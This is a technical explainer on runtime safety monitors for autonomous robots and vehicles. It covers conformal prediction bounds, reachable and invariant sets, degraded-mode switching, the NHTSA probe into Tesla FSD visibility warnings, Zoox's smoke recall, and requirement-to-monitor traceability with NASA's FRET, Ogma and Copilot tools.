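4. During a new encounter, the monitor subtracts C from the predicted margin and certifies the encounter as safe only if the result is positive.

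With 99 encounters and δ = 0.1, C is the 90th smallest error. If C is 0.6 metres and the predicted closest approach is 2.5 metres, the monitor can't certify the encounter, because the distance could fall to 1.9 metres.

The indirect method puts a region around each predicted future position, so an engineer can see which person is likely to come too close, and when. For all the regions to contain the actual positions over 15 future steps with 90% probability, the method allows each region a failure probability of 0.1/15. That requires at least 149 recorded encounters, compared with 9 for a single step, and makes the regions larger. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a less conservative approach that treats the largest scaled error in a whole run as a single score.

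Lindemann and colleagues tested the direct method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and a target of 95%, the bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, and every certificate of safety was correct. In a driving simulator with only 200 calibration runs, it held in 95 of 100 runs for each of two steering controllers. One certificate was wrong.

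The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over runs, so an unlucky calibration set can give less than 95%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measured this effect on vehicle movements recorded in the nuScenes driving dataset. Over 1,000 random splits, standard conformal prediction reached its 90% target on average, but only 55.4% of the individual calibrations did. A company that calibrates once and installs the result in every robot relies on a single calibration set, so it should prefer the stricter variants that the paper also tests, which add a margin to allow for an unlucky set.

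### When conditions shift

The coverage guarantee assumes that new encounters resemble the recorded ones. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) violated this assumption slightly in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. They calibrated an F-16 altitude monitor on data with a noise level of 3 feet and tested it at 3.5 feet. The ordinary method fell short of its 80% target, but the robust version reached it.

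The robust version assumes that the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest change in any event's probability, is at most ε. Developers can then compensate by calibrating for coverage of 1 − δ + ε instead of 1 − δ. In the F-16 example ε was 0.142, so the method was calibrated for about 94% coverage on the old data to ensure 80% on the new data.

By the same formula, a 90% guarantee becomes impossible once the shift reaches 0.1, because the bound would have to cover 100% of the old data, and no finite bound provides that. Developers also rarely know ε. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice developers often use it to set how much robustness to add.

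Rahaman and colleagues reduce the shift the margin must cover. Their system measures an indicator of current conditions, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces artificial calibration errors that match those conditions. In simulations with one vehicle and two moving obstacles, this approach with a robust margin kept coverage at the 90% target and safety near perfect in ten shifted environments. Fixed calibration data led to frequent violations when the vehicle followed its initial plan without corrections. Replanning at each step prevented many of these collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate doesn't show that the regions are valid.

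A shift can also make the regions too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated a predictor on slow vehicles and tested it on fast ones, which follow straighter paths. Coverage rose from 89.7% to 99.8%. The extra width is safe, but it would make a robot stop needlessly. Recalibrating on half the data from each new pedestrian scene kept average coverage at 90.9%, though a robot entering an unfamiliar street has no such data yet.

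The monitor itself can cause a shift. If it makes the robot keep further away from pedestrians, they may walk differently than they did in the old recordings. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for this by adding an allowance for how much each change in the safety margins can alter later errors.

Adaptive methods adjust the regions during operation, widening them after a miss and narrowing them after a run of successes. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) widens them more after a harmful miss than after a harmless one. Rahaman and colleagues point out that adaptive methods guarantee average coverage over time but don't ensure safety at each moment. For the delivery robot, a year of wide regions on empty pavements could keep average coverage on target despite several misses within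 a few seconds at a school gate.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis uses limits rather than probabilities to compute every state that the system and the people around it could reach within the horizon. It then checks whether any of these states breaks the rule. If none does and the limits are right, no violation can occur in that time.

The limits have to be realistic, or the robot can't operate. A person who runs at up to 5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres while the robot stops, so the robot would have to start braking whenever anyone was within 7.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 11 metres. Even then, the person could run up to the stationary robot. For automated cars, *SanDRA* (2025) therefore considers only legally feasible behaviour by other road users, with allowances for measurement and modelling errors, so its guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light. It also keeps ready a fail-safe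 plan that leads to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely.

The sets are also difficult to compute. Programs usually enclose each set in a simple shape, and the extra space inside that shape carries over into the next step. This is called the wrapping effect. Suppose a box of possible states turns by 45 degrees at every step, and the program draws a new upright box around it each time. The true set stays the same size, but the program's box becomes 1.41 times as wide per step, so an uncertainty of 10 centimetres grows to 3.2 metres after ten steps.

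*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that tight methods for nonlinear systems are usually too slow to run on board, and that missing a calculation deadline leaves the system without a safety check. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses faster but coarser interval calculations to compute reachable sets for every candidate path while the vehicle drives.

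### Safe sets computed in advance

Engineers can also do the heavy calculation before the trip. For a person who stands still, the delivery robot can stop in time as long as

d ≥ 2 + 0.5v + v²/3

where d is the distance in metres, v is the speed in metres per second, and the last two terms are the reaction and braking distances. The limit is 3.5 metres at full speed and 2.33 metres at 0.5 metres per second. States that satisfy this condition form a controlled invariant set, which means that from any state in the set, some allowed action keeps the system in it. The monitor only has to check whether the current state is still in the set, and it can warn before the robot leaves.

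*Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) applies the idea to a patrolling robot. Each part of the robot's area has an uncertainty value that falls while the robot observes that part and rises while it is elsewhere. In the paper's small example, a value can grow by 15% a second and must not exceed 4. At that rate, a value of 2 reaches 4 in just under five seconds. If the robot is six seconds away, a violation is already unavoidable, and a monitor that warns only when the value reaches 4 warns too late.

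A single invariant set for the whole area quickly becomes too complex. Computing one for two parts took 3,319 seconds, while computing a separate set for each took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds. Nenchev and Sotiriadis therefore compute one set per part and check them all during the patrol. In a real labyrinth with ten parts, they let a four-wheeled robot loiter and neglect two parts. The monitor warned before the values reached their limits and raised no false alarms in three trials with different starting conditions. Each check took 0.3 milliseconds.

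They also prove that the separate checks together are equivalent to the single large set, but the proof depends on an odd definition that requires every allowed movement to keep the robot in the set. Taken literally, this rules out almost every state, because a robot that stands still outside a part lets that part's value grow without limit. Under the usual definition, which requires only one suitable movement, the equivalence fails. For example, if the robot is midway between two parts, four seconds from each, and both values are 2, it can reach either part in time, so both separate checks pass, but it can't reach both in time. The labyrinth results are encouraging about early warnings, but they don't support the claim that the monitor misses nothing.

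The method also assumes the measured position is accurate. Nenchev and Sotiriadis suggest adding safety margins to allow for noise, and warn that an attacker who falsifies the measurements could hide a violation. They do not consider moving obstacles, so a delivery robot could use this approach to monitor its battery or route but would need another method for pedestrians.

### Choosing what to measure

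A monitor can sometimes reduce its uncertainty through active perception, which means choosing where to look. This matters when the robot can't process or transmit everything at once. Suppose the delivery robot can examine either a shop doorway or a stretch of open pavement in detail. It estimates a probability of 0.5 that someone will step into its path from the doorway, and 0.02 that someone will do so from the pavement.

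Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The doorway has an entropy of 1 bit and the pavement 0.14 bits. If the detailed look has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-detection rate of 0.2, examining the doorway lowers its entropy by 0.40 bits on average, to 0.60. Even a perfect look at the pavement could lower its entropy by only 0.14 bits, so the robot should examine the doorway.

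Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, train a neural network to choose which sensors to query. Training minimises the entropy of whether a violation will occur within the next k steps, plus a penalty for using and switching sensors. Querying a sensor about someone behind a fence who can't reach the robot therefore doesn't help, because it wouldn't reduce that entropy.

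In the simulation, a robot carries a chemical between laboratories on a map of 45 places and must avoid moving obstacles. The monitor can query one of ten proximity sensors per step, and each has a 15% chance of missing an object that is there. The Brier score below is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25.

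| Steps ahead | Random queries | Trained choice of queries | Perfect knowledge of the present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

Trained selection of sensor queries improves on random queries by 69% at one step ahead and by 31% at fifteen. Most of that decline comes from future chance events that no sensor can remove, since predictions are much worse at fifteen steps even with perfect knowledge of the present. At every horizon tested, trained selection closed between 69% and 75% of the gap between random queries and perfect knowledge, with 12% to 15% less sensor use than random selection. With a higher penalty on queries, it still predicted better than random selection with about 73% less sensor use.

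But random choice is a weak baseline. A simple rule, such as querying the sensor nearest the robot's expected position, might have done nearly as well, but Udupa and Fu did not test one. The monitor also had the correct probabilities for all movements and sensor errors, which would not be available on a real street. Entropy also has a weakness for safety work, because it treats probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 as equally uncertain. A monitor for the 2-metre rule should probably give more weight to measurements that could reveal a person than to ones that could only rule one out.

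## Recognising a degraded state and responding in time

When heavy rain starts, the delivery robot's monitors may raise several alarms at once because the lidar's residuals grow, the camera images look unfamiliar and the pedestrian detector's confidence falls. These alarms don't specify a safe driving speed, so the robot has to use them to estimate what it can still do safely, such as how far away it would reliably detect a person.

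### From sensor health to a capability judgement

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends that sensors report their health, the age of their data and their uncertainty with each reading. Averaging such reports into one score is risky because it can hide a serious problem. If a robot rates its hardware at 1, the freshness of its data at 1 and its visibility at 0.1, the average is 0.7, which looks tolerable even though the robot can hardly see.

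It is safer to work in metres and follow the structure of the task. To keep 2 metres from people, the robot has to recognise a person and also measure the distance, so the shorter of those two ranges counts. If either of two sensors can measure the distance, the longer of their ranges counts. Suppose raindrops on the lidar's window limit its reliable range to 4 metres. The camera still recognises people at 12 metres, but its distance estimates are good enough only up to 3. The usable range is then

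min(12, max(4, 3)) = 4 metres

This range determines a top speed. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, and the robot reacts after half a second and brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs a range of

2.75 + 1.5v + v²/3 metres

where v is its speed. At its normal 1.5 metres per second it needs 5.75 metres. With only 4 metres, it can drive at no more than 0.72 metres per second. Old data reduce the range further. At that speed, robot and person approach each other at 2.2 metres per second, so a reading that is 0.3 seconds old costs another 0.7 metres.

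The usable range is harder to measure than to use, because an empty pavement and a blind camera both produce no detections. The robot can check whether it detects a mapped wall, and developers can also use labelled recordings to convert a perception score into metres. If the detector found 99% of people up to 12 metres away in familiar images, but only up to 5 metres away in unfamiliar ones, the robot can assume 5 metres whenever the unfamiliarity score is high. The accuracy of that figure depends on the recordings, and a detector that has not been tested in snow has no reliable range for it.

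### Switching between modes

A state machine is a list of modes with rules for moving between them. The delivery robot could use three:

| Mode | Behaviour | Range needed | Moves to a more cautious mode | Moves to a less cautious mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Drives at up to 1.5 m/s | 5.75 m | Below 6 m | – |
| Restricted | Drives at up to 0.7 m/s | 3.96 m | Below 4 m | Above 7 m for 10 seconds |
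| Fallback | Stops at the edge of the pavement and calls an operator | – | – | Above 5 m for 10 seconds |

If the range drops suddenly to 3 metres, or the monitor stops reporting, the robot goes straight from normal to fallback without waiting for a diagnosis. According to the survey, the same principle applies to faults in general, and high-risk work should not continue unchanged just because nobody has classified the fault yet.

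Restricted mode starts at 6 metres and ends at 7 because the range estimate is noisy. Suppose the true range is 6 metres, the robot estimates it once a second, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. With a single threshold at 6 metres, half the estimates would fall on each side, and the robot would change mode every two seconds on average. With an exit threshold of 7 metres, only about one estimate in 2,300 would be high enough to count towards leaving restricted mode, and ten in a row would almost never occur. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to stop a boiler from switching on and off constantly.

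Because of the gap, if the rain eases and the range settles at 6.5 metres, the robot stays slow for the rest of the day even though it could safely drive at full speed. That is usually acceptable, since a late parcel matters less than an injured pedestrian. Exit rules can also leave a robot stuck. A robot that has stopped 3 metres from a wall can't measure a range of 5 metres in that direction, however clear the air is, so an operator or a second camera has to confirm that it can see again.

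After some faults, a timer is not enough to decide when a robot should leave its degraded state. If someone has knocked the lidar out of place, ten seconds of plausible readings are poor evidence that it is accurate. The survey requires the conditions for normal operation to hold again before the robot resumes, and it treats permission to resume as a separate decision from recovery. The Hakuto-R lander had the opposite problem, because its software rejected an altimeter that was working correctly and had no way to readmit it.

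### A time budget for poor visibility

At motorway speed, the response has to start much earlier. A car that travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brakes at 6 m/s² needs

30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres

to stop. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, the car covers another 45 metres first. The warning is therefore due before the car's usable sight falls below 120 metres. At that moment, the car can still detect a stationary obstacle anywhere in the stretch it needs for stopping.

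A warning at 60 metres comes far too late. If a stationary car is just beyond that distance, the driver has about 15 metres left to brake and hits it at about 27 metres per second (97 km/h).

The figure of 1.5 seconds assumes a driver who is watching the road. This table gives the distance from the warning to a standstill if the driver takes longer:

| Speed | 1.5 seconds to react | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
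|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 23 m | 58 m | 108 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 63 m | 133 m | 233 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 120 m | 225 m | 375 m |

The system's own delays also add to the distance budget. If it takes 0.5 seconds to recognise fog and 0.2 seconds to issue the alert, the budget at 30 metres per second grows from 120 to 141 metres. The survey warns against using average delays for such calculations. If recognition takes 3 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases, those cases need 216 metres. A wet road that halves deceleration to 3 m/s² adds 75 metres to each of these figures.

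To keep to this budget, the car must know how far it can see. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, in proportion to exp(−kd), where d is the distance and k depends on the fog's density. Suppose a road sign 50 metres ahead has half its normal contrast. Then k = ln 2 / 50 = 0.0139 per metre. If the detector needs at least 20% of normal contrast, it works up to

ln 5 / 0.0139 = 116 metres

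so the warning is already overdue. The estimate is too optimistic if thicker fog lies beyond the sign. It doesn't work for glare either, which may blind the camera in only one part of the image, possibly the part with the car ahead.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A restricted mode still relies on the same complicated software, which may be at fault. In the Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one. A decision module checks the complex controller's effect on the system and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a violation.

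On the delivery robot, the complex controller could be a learned planner that steers through crowds, and the simple controller could be a short program that brakes in a straight line. The decision module can use the robot's precomputed safe set, which is d ≥ 2 + 0.5v + v²/3 when the person is standing still. The module has to look one step ahead because it can't intervene again until its next check.

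Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second, 3 metres from a person. The limit at that speed is 2.83 metres, so the robot is still safe. But in the 0.1 seconds before the next check, the planner could accelerate it to 1.1 metres per second. The distance would then fall to 2.90 metres and the limit would rise to 2.95, so the decision module must switch now.

This arrangement greatly reduces the verification needed. Engineers have to prove that the braking program and the decision module work, but they do not have to verify the planner, because the worst it can do is trigger the switch. They can also replace the planner without repeating the proof, provided the robot's brakes, weight and top acceleration stay the same.

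The proof still assumes correct inputs. If the decision module takes the label "post" from the same network as the planner, it may not apply the 2-metre rule. It could instead treat every lidar return as a person, which removes the network from the safety argument but makes the robot stop for lamp posts. A sensible compromise is to let the planner pass recognised posts only at very low speed. The survey adds that the task software should not be able to override local collision protection, which should work without a network connection.

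Simplex also needs a simple action that is safe in the current situation. Braking is nearly always safe for a robot moving at walking pace, but it may not be for a car in the fast lane.

### Slowing, stopping, remote help and driver takeover

Slowing down is the mildest response and often the most useful. Slowing from 30 to 15 metres per second cuts the car's total stopping distance from 120 to 41 metres. If the car can detect obstacles 60 metres ahead and takes 1.5 seconds to react, it can drive at up to 19.3 metres per second, or about 70 km/h, and still stop in time.

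Stopping in the lane can be dangerous in fog because the drivers behind can't see far either. Suppose the next car approaches from behind at 30 m/s, and its driver also sees 60 metres, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the car ahead has stopped in the lane, the driver hits it at 27 m/s. If it is still moving, the driver only has to slow to its speed, and 60 metres is enough to do so if the difference is at most 19.3 m/s. The car ahead should therefore drive at 10.7 m/s or more.

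The safe speed lies between 10.7 and 19.3 metres per second. As the fog thickens, this range narrows, and once visibility falls below about 41 metres, no speed satisfies both conditions. The car then has to leave the lane, for example for the hard shoulder, and it should start while it can still see the way there, which a single threshold for "stop" would not account for.

TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns two cars that reportedly came to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts. This illustrates what stopping in a traffic lane can lead to, but it doesn't establish that poor visibility or a fallback caused the stops.

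The survey notes that an immediate stop could cause a fall or a burn if a robot is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. It recommends a response that depends on the task, such as setting the load down first. The robot must also keep enough charge for that response, so a delivery robot should turn back while it can still reach a safe parking place.

Remote operators are most useful after a vehicle has brought itself to a safe place and needs advice on how to continue. A car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in the 10 seconds an operator might need to understand the scene. The operator also sees the road through the car's cameras, so fog or glare hides the same obstacles from both.

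Remote assistance can also fail when many vehicles need it at once. Suppose each of a company's 100 robots requests help twice an hour for three minutes. On average, ten operators are busy. If a downpour makes all 100 robots request help at the same moment, ten operators need half an hour to deal with them, and the last robots wait 27 minutes. Waymo's requests for confirmation piled up in a similar way during the San Francisco power cut. If the connection fails, the survey recommends disabling any function that depends on it while keeping braking and other protective functions on board.

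Driver takeover adds an observer who doesn't rely on the car's sensors, but it only helps if the driver is watching the road. In a 2024 analysis of Autopilot, an older Tesla driver-assistance system, NHTSA considered 211 crashes, in which 14 people died and 49 were injured. It explained that crashes are often severe when Autopilot encounters something it can't handle while the driver is not paying attention, because neither reacts properly.

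After sounding the alert, the car should begin to slow and keep steering until the driver has taken over. If it gives up control at the moment of the alert, nobody steers for the first 45 metres at motorway speed. The car also needs a fallback in case the driver never takes over.

With driver assistance, the human has to supervise the whole time and is the fallback, so a timely warning can be essential to safety. A driverless car has no driver to warn, so it has to recognise the degraded state and reach a safe condition on its own, although a remote operator may help afterwards.

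### The US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but it is legally and technically a driver-assistance system. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

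On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency has to take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

The alleged defect had become more specific by 2026. The 2024 document described it as a failure of FSD's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) instead describes it as a failure of FSD's degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla developed that system in 2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. That choice raises the wider argument over sensor variety.

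By then, the agency had counted nine crashes, one fatal and another with an injury. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

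Investigators made these observations about particular crashes. A safety defect across the whole fleet is still an allegation, and NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns". The 3.2 million is the number of vehicles under investigation, not the number that have failed.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Its own analysis concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning that still came too late, and the analysis gives no reason to think the update would have helped in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

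The count of nine is also uncertain. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. This kind of defect is easy to undercount, because searching the records for visibility alerts finds only the cases in which the system detected a problem. To find the others, someone has to examine the images or circumstances of each crash. Without a reliable count, nobody can calculate how often the system fails or compare its failure rate before and after the update.

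On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the parts of a time budget. For each condition in which FSD hands over control, and for each level of severity, it requested four intervals:

- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from initial detection to any alert to the driver
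- from the alert to disengagement.

In a hypothetical example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second takes 1 second to recognise a degraded state and another 0.5 seconds to alert the driver, who reacts 1.5 seconds later. The car covers 90 metres before braking starts and needs 165 metres in all to stop. If FSD disengages 0.5 seconds after the alert, no one controls the car for 1 second. The agency also asked what the car does before FSD disengages, such as braking, and how far its cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For every crash, it asked for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

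According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver who is looking at the road may notice a silent message late or not at all. But removing the chime could have a reasonable motive, because it may reduce needless alerts, which drivers learn to ignore. NHTSA also asked for counts of correct, false and missed detections, and for any changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, since a threshold that prevents false alarms can also suppress real ones.

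Tesla's public position is mixed. In its manuals, as NHTSA notes in an earlier letter, Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times, and it states in a website footnote that FSD does not make the car autonomous. On that view, the driver can see fog or a low sun as well as anyone and should respond without being told. But Tesla has also written that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in April 2025 it told investors that direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In its July letter, NHTSA quotes such statements and asks Tesla whether they are accurate.

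A driver can see the glare but not how it affects the camera. Someone who clearly sees the car ahead has little reason to suspect that FSD no longer detects it, and may wait for FSD to brake. NHTSA suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they needed to intervene. Drivers still have a duty to supervise attentively, but they can supervise much better if a warning arrives in time.

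Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment in March, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’*. The July letter, which Tesla had to answer by 12 August 2026, also asked whether the company intended to file a recall for each relevant update and, if not, why. In early December 2026, the investigation still appeared to be open. No recall, formal defect finding or detailed public reply from Tesla had emerged, so the intervals needed to judge whether drivers get enough time were still unknown.

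### Zoox's recall over smoke

On 20 June 2026, a driverless robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, came upon a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. The car had no passengers. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), it entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker, and firefighters closed two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind.

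Zoox filed a recall on 8 July for all 105 vehicles with the software, which it says may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. The defect could cause a crash or obstruct emergency crews. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US car-safety official had warned the week before of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers.

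Zoox writes that it investigated the root cause, but it left that field blank in both the original and the amended recall report. The smoke may have blocked the sensors' view, or the sensors may have detected it and the software may have failed to treat it as a danger. Better visibility estimates would help in the first case but not in the second. Braking for every cloud of steam from a manhole would also be a nuisance.

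As an interim measure, Zoox strengthened its existing procedures for keeping cars away from active fires, which reduces the risk even if the cars recognise smoke no better. In its first filing, it also promised new software intended to improve how the cars detect and respond to heavy smoke. According to the amended filing, Zoox released the update on 15 July to all affected cars in use on public roads, but only later driving can show whether it works.

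Zoox acknowledged a defect 18 days after one event, while the Tesla investigation had by then been open for almost 21 months. This difference is weak evidence of which technology is safer. Zoox owns and controls all 105 of its cars, so it can update and recall them comparatively easily. The Tesla investigation covers millions of privately owned cars with different hardware, and part of the dispute is how much a supervising driver should notice unaided. That question did not arise for Zoox, whose car had no supervising driver. The car did brake and stop, but it was already inside the fire scene, where even a stationary car can block a fire engine.

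## Linking requirements to monitors and monitor results

After an event such as the one in the smoke, engineers have to find out which requirement the vehicle broke, whether a monitor should have detected the violation, and which safety claims they can no longer make. This is slow unless someone has kept a record that links each requirement, in both directions, to its design, tests, monitors and field results. Engineers call such a record traceability.

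### The 2-metre rule from hazard to claim

This table follows the delivery robot's 2-metre rule through seven linked records, with made-up entries:

| Link | Identifier | Content | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | HAZ-03 | The robot hits a person | Safety engineer |
| Safety objective | OBJ-03 | The robot stays at least 2 metres from people | Safety engineer |
| Observable condition | REQ-031 | Estimated distance is at least 2.15 + 0.5v + v²/3 metres. Assumed distance error: up to 0.15 metres | Perception team |
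| Monitor | MON-031, software 4.2 | Checks REQ-031 ten times a second. Response: brake | Control team |
| Logged verdict | LOG-031 | "Violated" if the estimate falls below 1.85 metres, with time, robot, speed and software version | Data team |
| Fleet indicator | SPI-031 | Violations per 1,000 km, checked weekly. Threshold: 1. Response: limit all robots to 0.7 m/s | Operations manager |
| Safety claim | CLM-03 | With software 4.2, the robots break the 2-metre rule at most once per 1,000 km | Head of safety |

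The condition is the safe set for a person who stands still, plus 0.15 metres for sensor error. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot brakes when its estimate falls below 3.65 metres. The log uses a threshold of 1.85 metres because the true distance is certainly below 2 metres when the estimate is below 1.85, as long as the error bound holds.

Suppose robot 17 passes a man at an estimated 1.7 metres. The monitor logs a violation, which counts toward that week's total for SPI-031. If the total exceeds the threshold, the operations manager slows the fleet and the head of safety has to revise or withdraw CLM-03. An engineer looking for the cause follows the links in reverse, from the claim to the indicator to the log entries. She might find that most of the violations come from robots that had their lidars replaced at the same workshop. A log message containing only "distance alarm" would not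 show which limit or software version applied at the time.

### Turning a hazard into a condition

Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers derived monitor rules for a mobile industrial robot from a hazard analysis called HAZOP-UML. In a HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "no", "late" and "more" to the steps of a system's intended use and asks what could go wrong. For the delivery robot, "brake" with "late" means the robot brakes too late, causing a collision. "Measured distance" with "more" means the robot overestimates its distance from people and passes them too closely.

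The analysis gives objectives in plain language, such as the industrial robot's rule that it must not collide with a human. Engineers can derive the comparison of braking distance and laser range from this rule in three steps:

1. A human is an obstacle, so a robot that hits no obstacles hits no humans.
2. The robot avoids a stationary obstacle if it can stop before reaching it.
3. The robot's speed gives its braking distance, and a laser gives the distance to the obstacle. The monitor compares the two.

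The first step makes the rule easy to check by replacing "human" with "anything the laser senses". This does little harm in a factory, since the robot shouldn't hit pallets either.

The delivery robot can't take this step, because it has to pass lamp posts and needs its neural network to tell them from people. A rule about the raw camera image wouldn't help, because no threshold on brightness or colour can identify a person. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers have to express the objective through the learned model's inputs, internal values or outputs.

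REQ-031 therefore concerns the distance to the nearest *detected* person. The objective needs a second requirement, for instance that the network detects 99.9% of people within 6 metres. No sensor on the robot can check that directly, so the monitor for this second requirement has to rely on indirect signs, such as unfamiliar images.

Hazard analysis can still narrow down which errors a monitor must catch. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and colleagues, who found that an obstacle detector's errors endanger a car only at certain speeds and distances. The delivery robot can safely miss someone 15 metres away if it detects them by the time they are 6 metres away, so a monitor could ignore such misses and concentrate on nearby objects.

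### From structured English to monitor code

Writing monitor code by hand can introduce mistakes between the requirement and the program. NASA and its partners have developed three tools that automate most of this step, and Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, describe how they work together:

1. In FRET, an engineer writes the requirement in restricted English with up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic.
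2. Ogma converts the result into a specification for a monitor. It also generates the surrounding program that collects the monitor's inputs and publishes its alarms.
3. Copilot compiles the specification into C code that runs in predictable time.

The delivery robot's slowing rule could read "whenever distance < 3 robot shall within 1 seconds satisfy speed <= 0.5". "Whenever" makes the requirement apply at every moment a person is within 3 metres. FRET also allows conditions that trigger a requirement only at the moment they become true. With that kind of condition, the robot could slow down once, speed up again beside the same person, and still comply. Engineers can try out such cases in FRET's simulator before they generate any code.

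Engineers can also write directly in Copilot's language. For REQ-031, the core would be:

```
distance, speed :: Stream Float
distance = extern "person_distance" Nothing
speed    = extern "speed" Nothing

spec = trigger "handlerREQ_031"
  (distance < 2.15 + 0.5 * speed + speed * speed / 3)
  [arg distance, arg speed]
```

The `extern` lines read values from the robot's software. When the condition in brackets is true, the monitor calls the named function and passes it both values. The function could apply the brakes.

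Ogma builds the function's name from the requirement's identifier, so an investigator can trace an alarm to the sentence in FRET. In the 2022 version for ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, the alarm was an empty message. It showed that the robot had broken a requirement but did not give the distance, speed or time. Perez and colleagues were looking into adding such information, which an investigator would need.

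*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Copilot monitors flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify the flights, the team supplied a proof that the C code matched its specification, evidence that the monitors used limited time and memory, and random tests for crashes. This evidence supports the claim that the monitors were safe to carry, but it doesn't establish how many dangerous mode changes they would catch.

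The proof came from CopilotVerifier, which checks each generated monitor instead of the whole compiler. During development, it exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one where the C code gave the sign of 0 as 1, although Copilot defines it as 0. The proof still relies on other software, including the Clang compiler, and it can't show that 2 metres was the right distance to require.

Copilot's history also shows that a monitor can work without an argument connecting it to an identified hazard. *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (Goodloe, Scott and Perez, 2024) reports that the project began in 2008 and flew its monitors in research tests, but that in those early years the team never argued to flight-safety staff that the monitors reduced hazards identified in a hazard analysis. When NASA engineers later wanted monitors for unsafe mode changes and loss of separation,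 the monitors counted as critical flight software and needed approval from safety officials.

NASA's Troupe project, a group of rovers that map their surroundings, has built almost the whole chain from requirements to monitor results. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hazard that a rover has a wrong estimate of its position. A Kalman filter smooths the noisy position sensor, but very large errors can make the filter diverge, so the team added checks for out-of-range values and impossible jumps. Requirement L5-LOC-001 requires a runtime monitor to flag any invalid change of location it detects. The team used FRET, Ogma and Copilot to turn this requirement into a monitor, and the ground control software displayed the monitored properties live.

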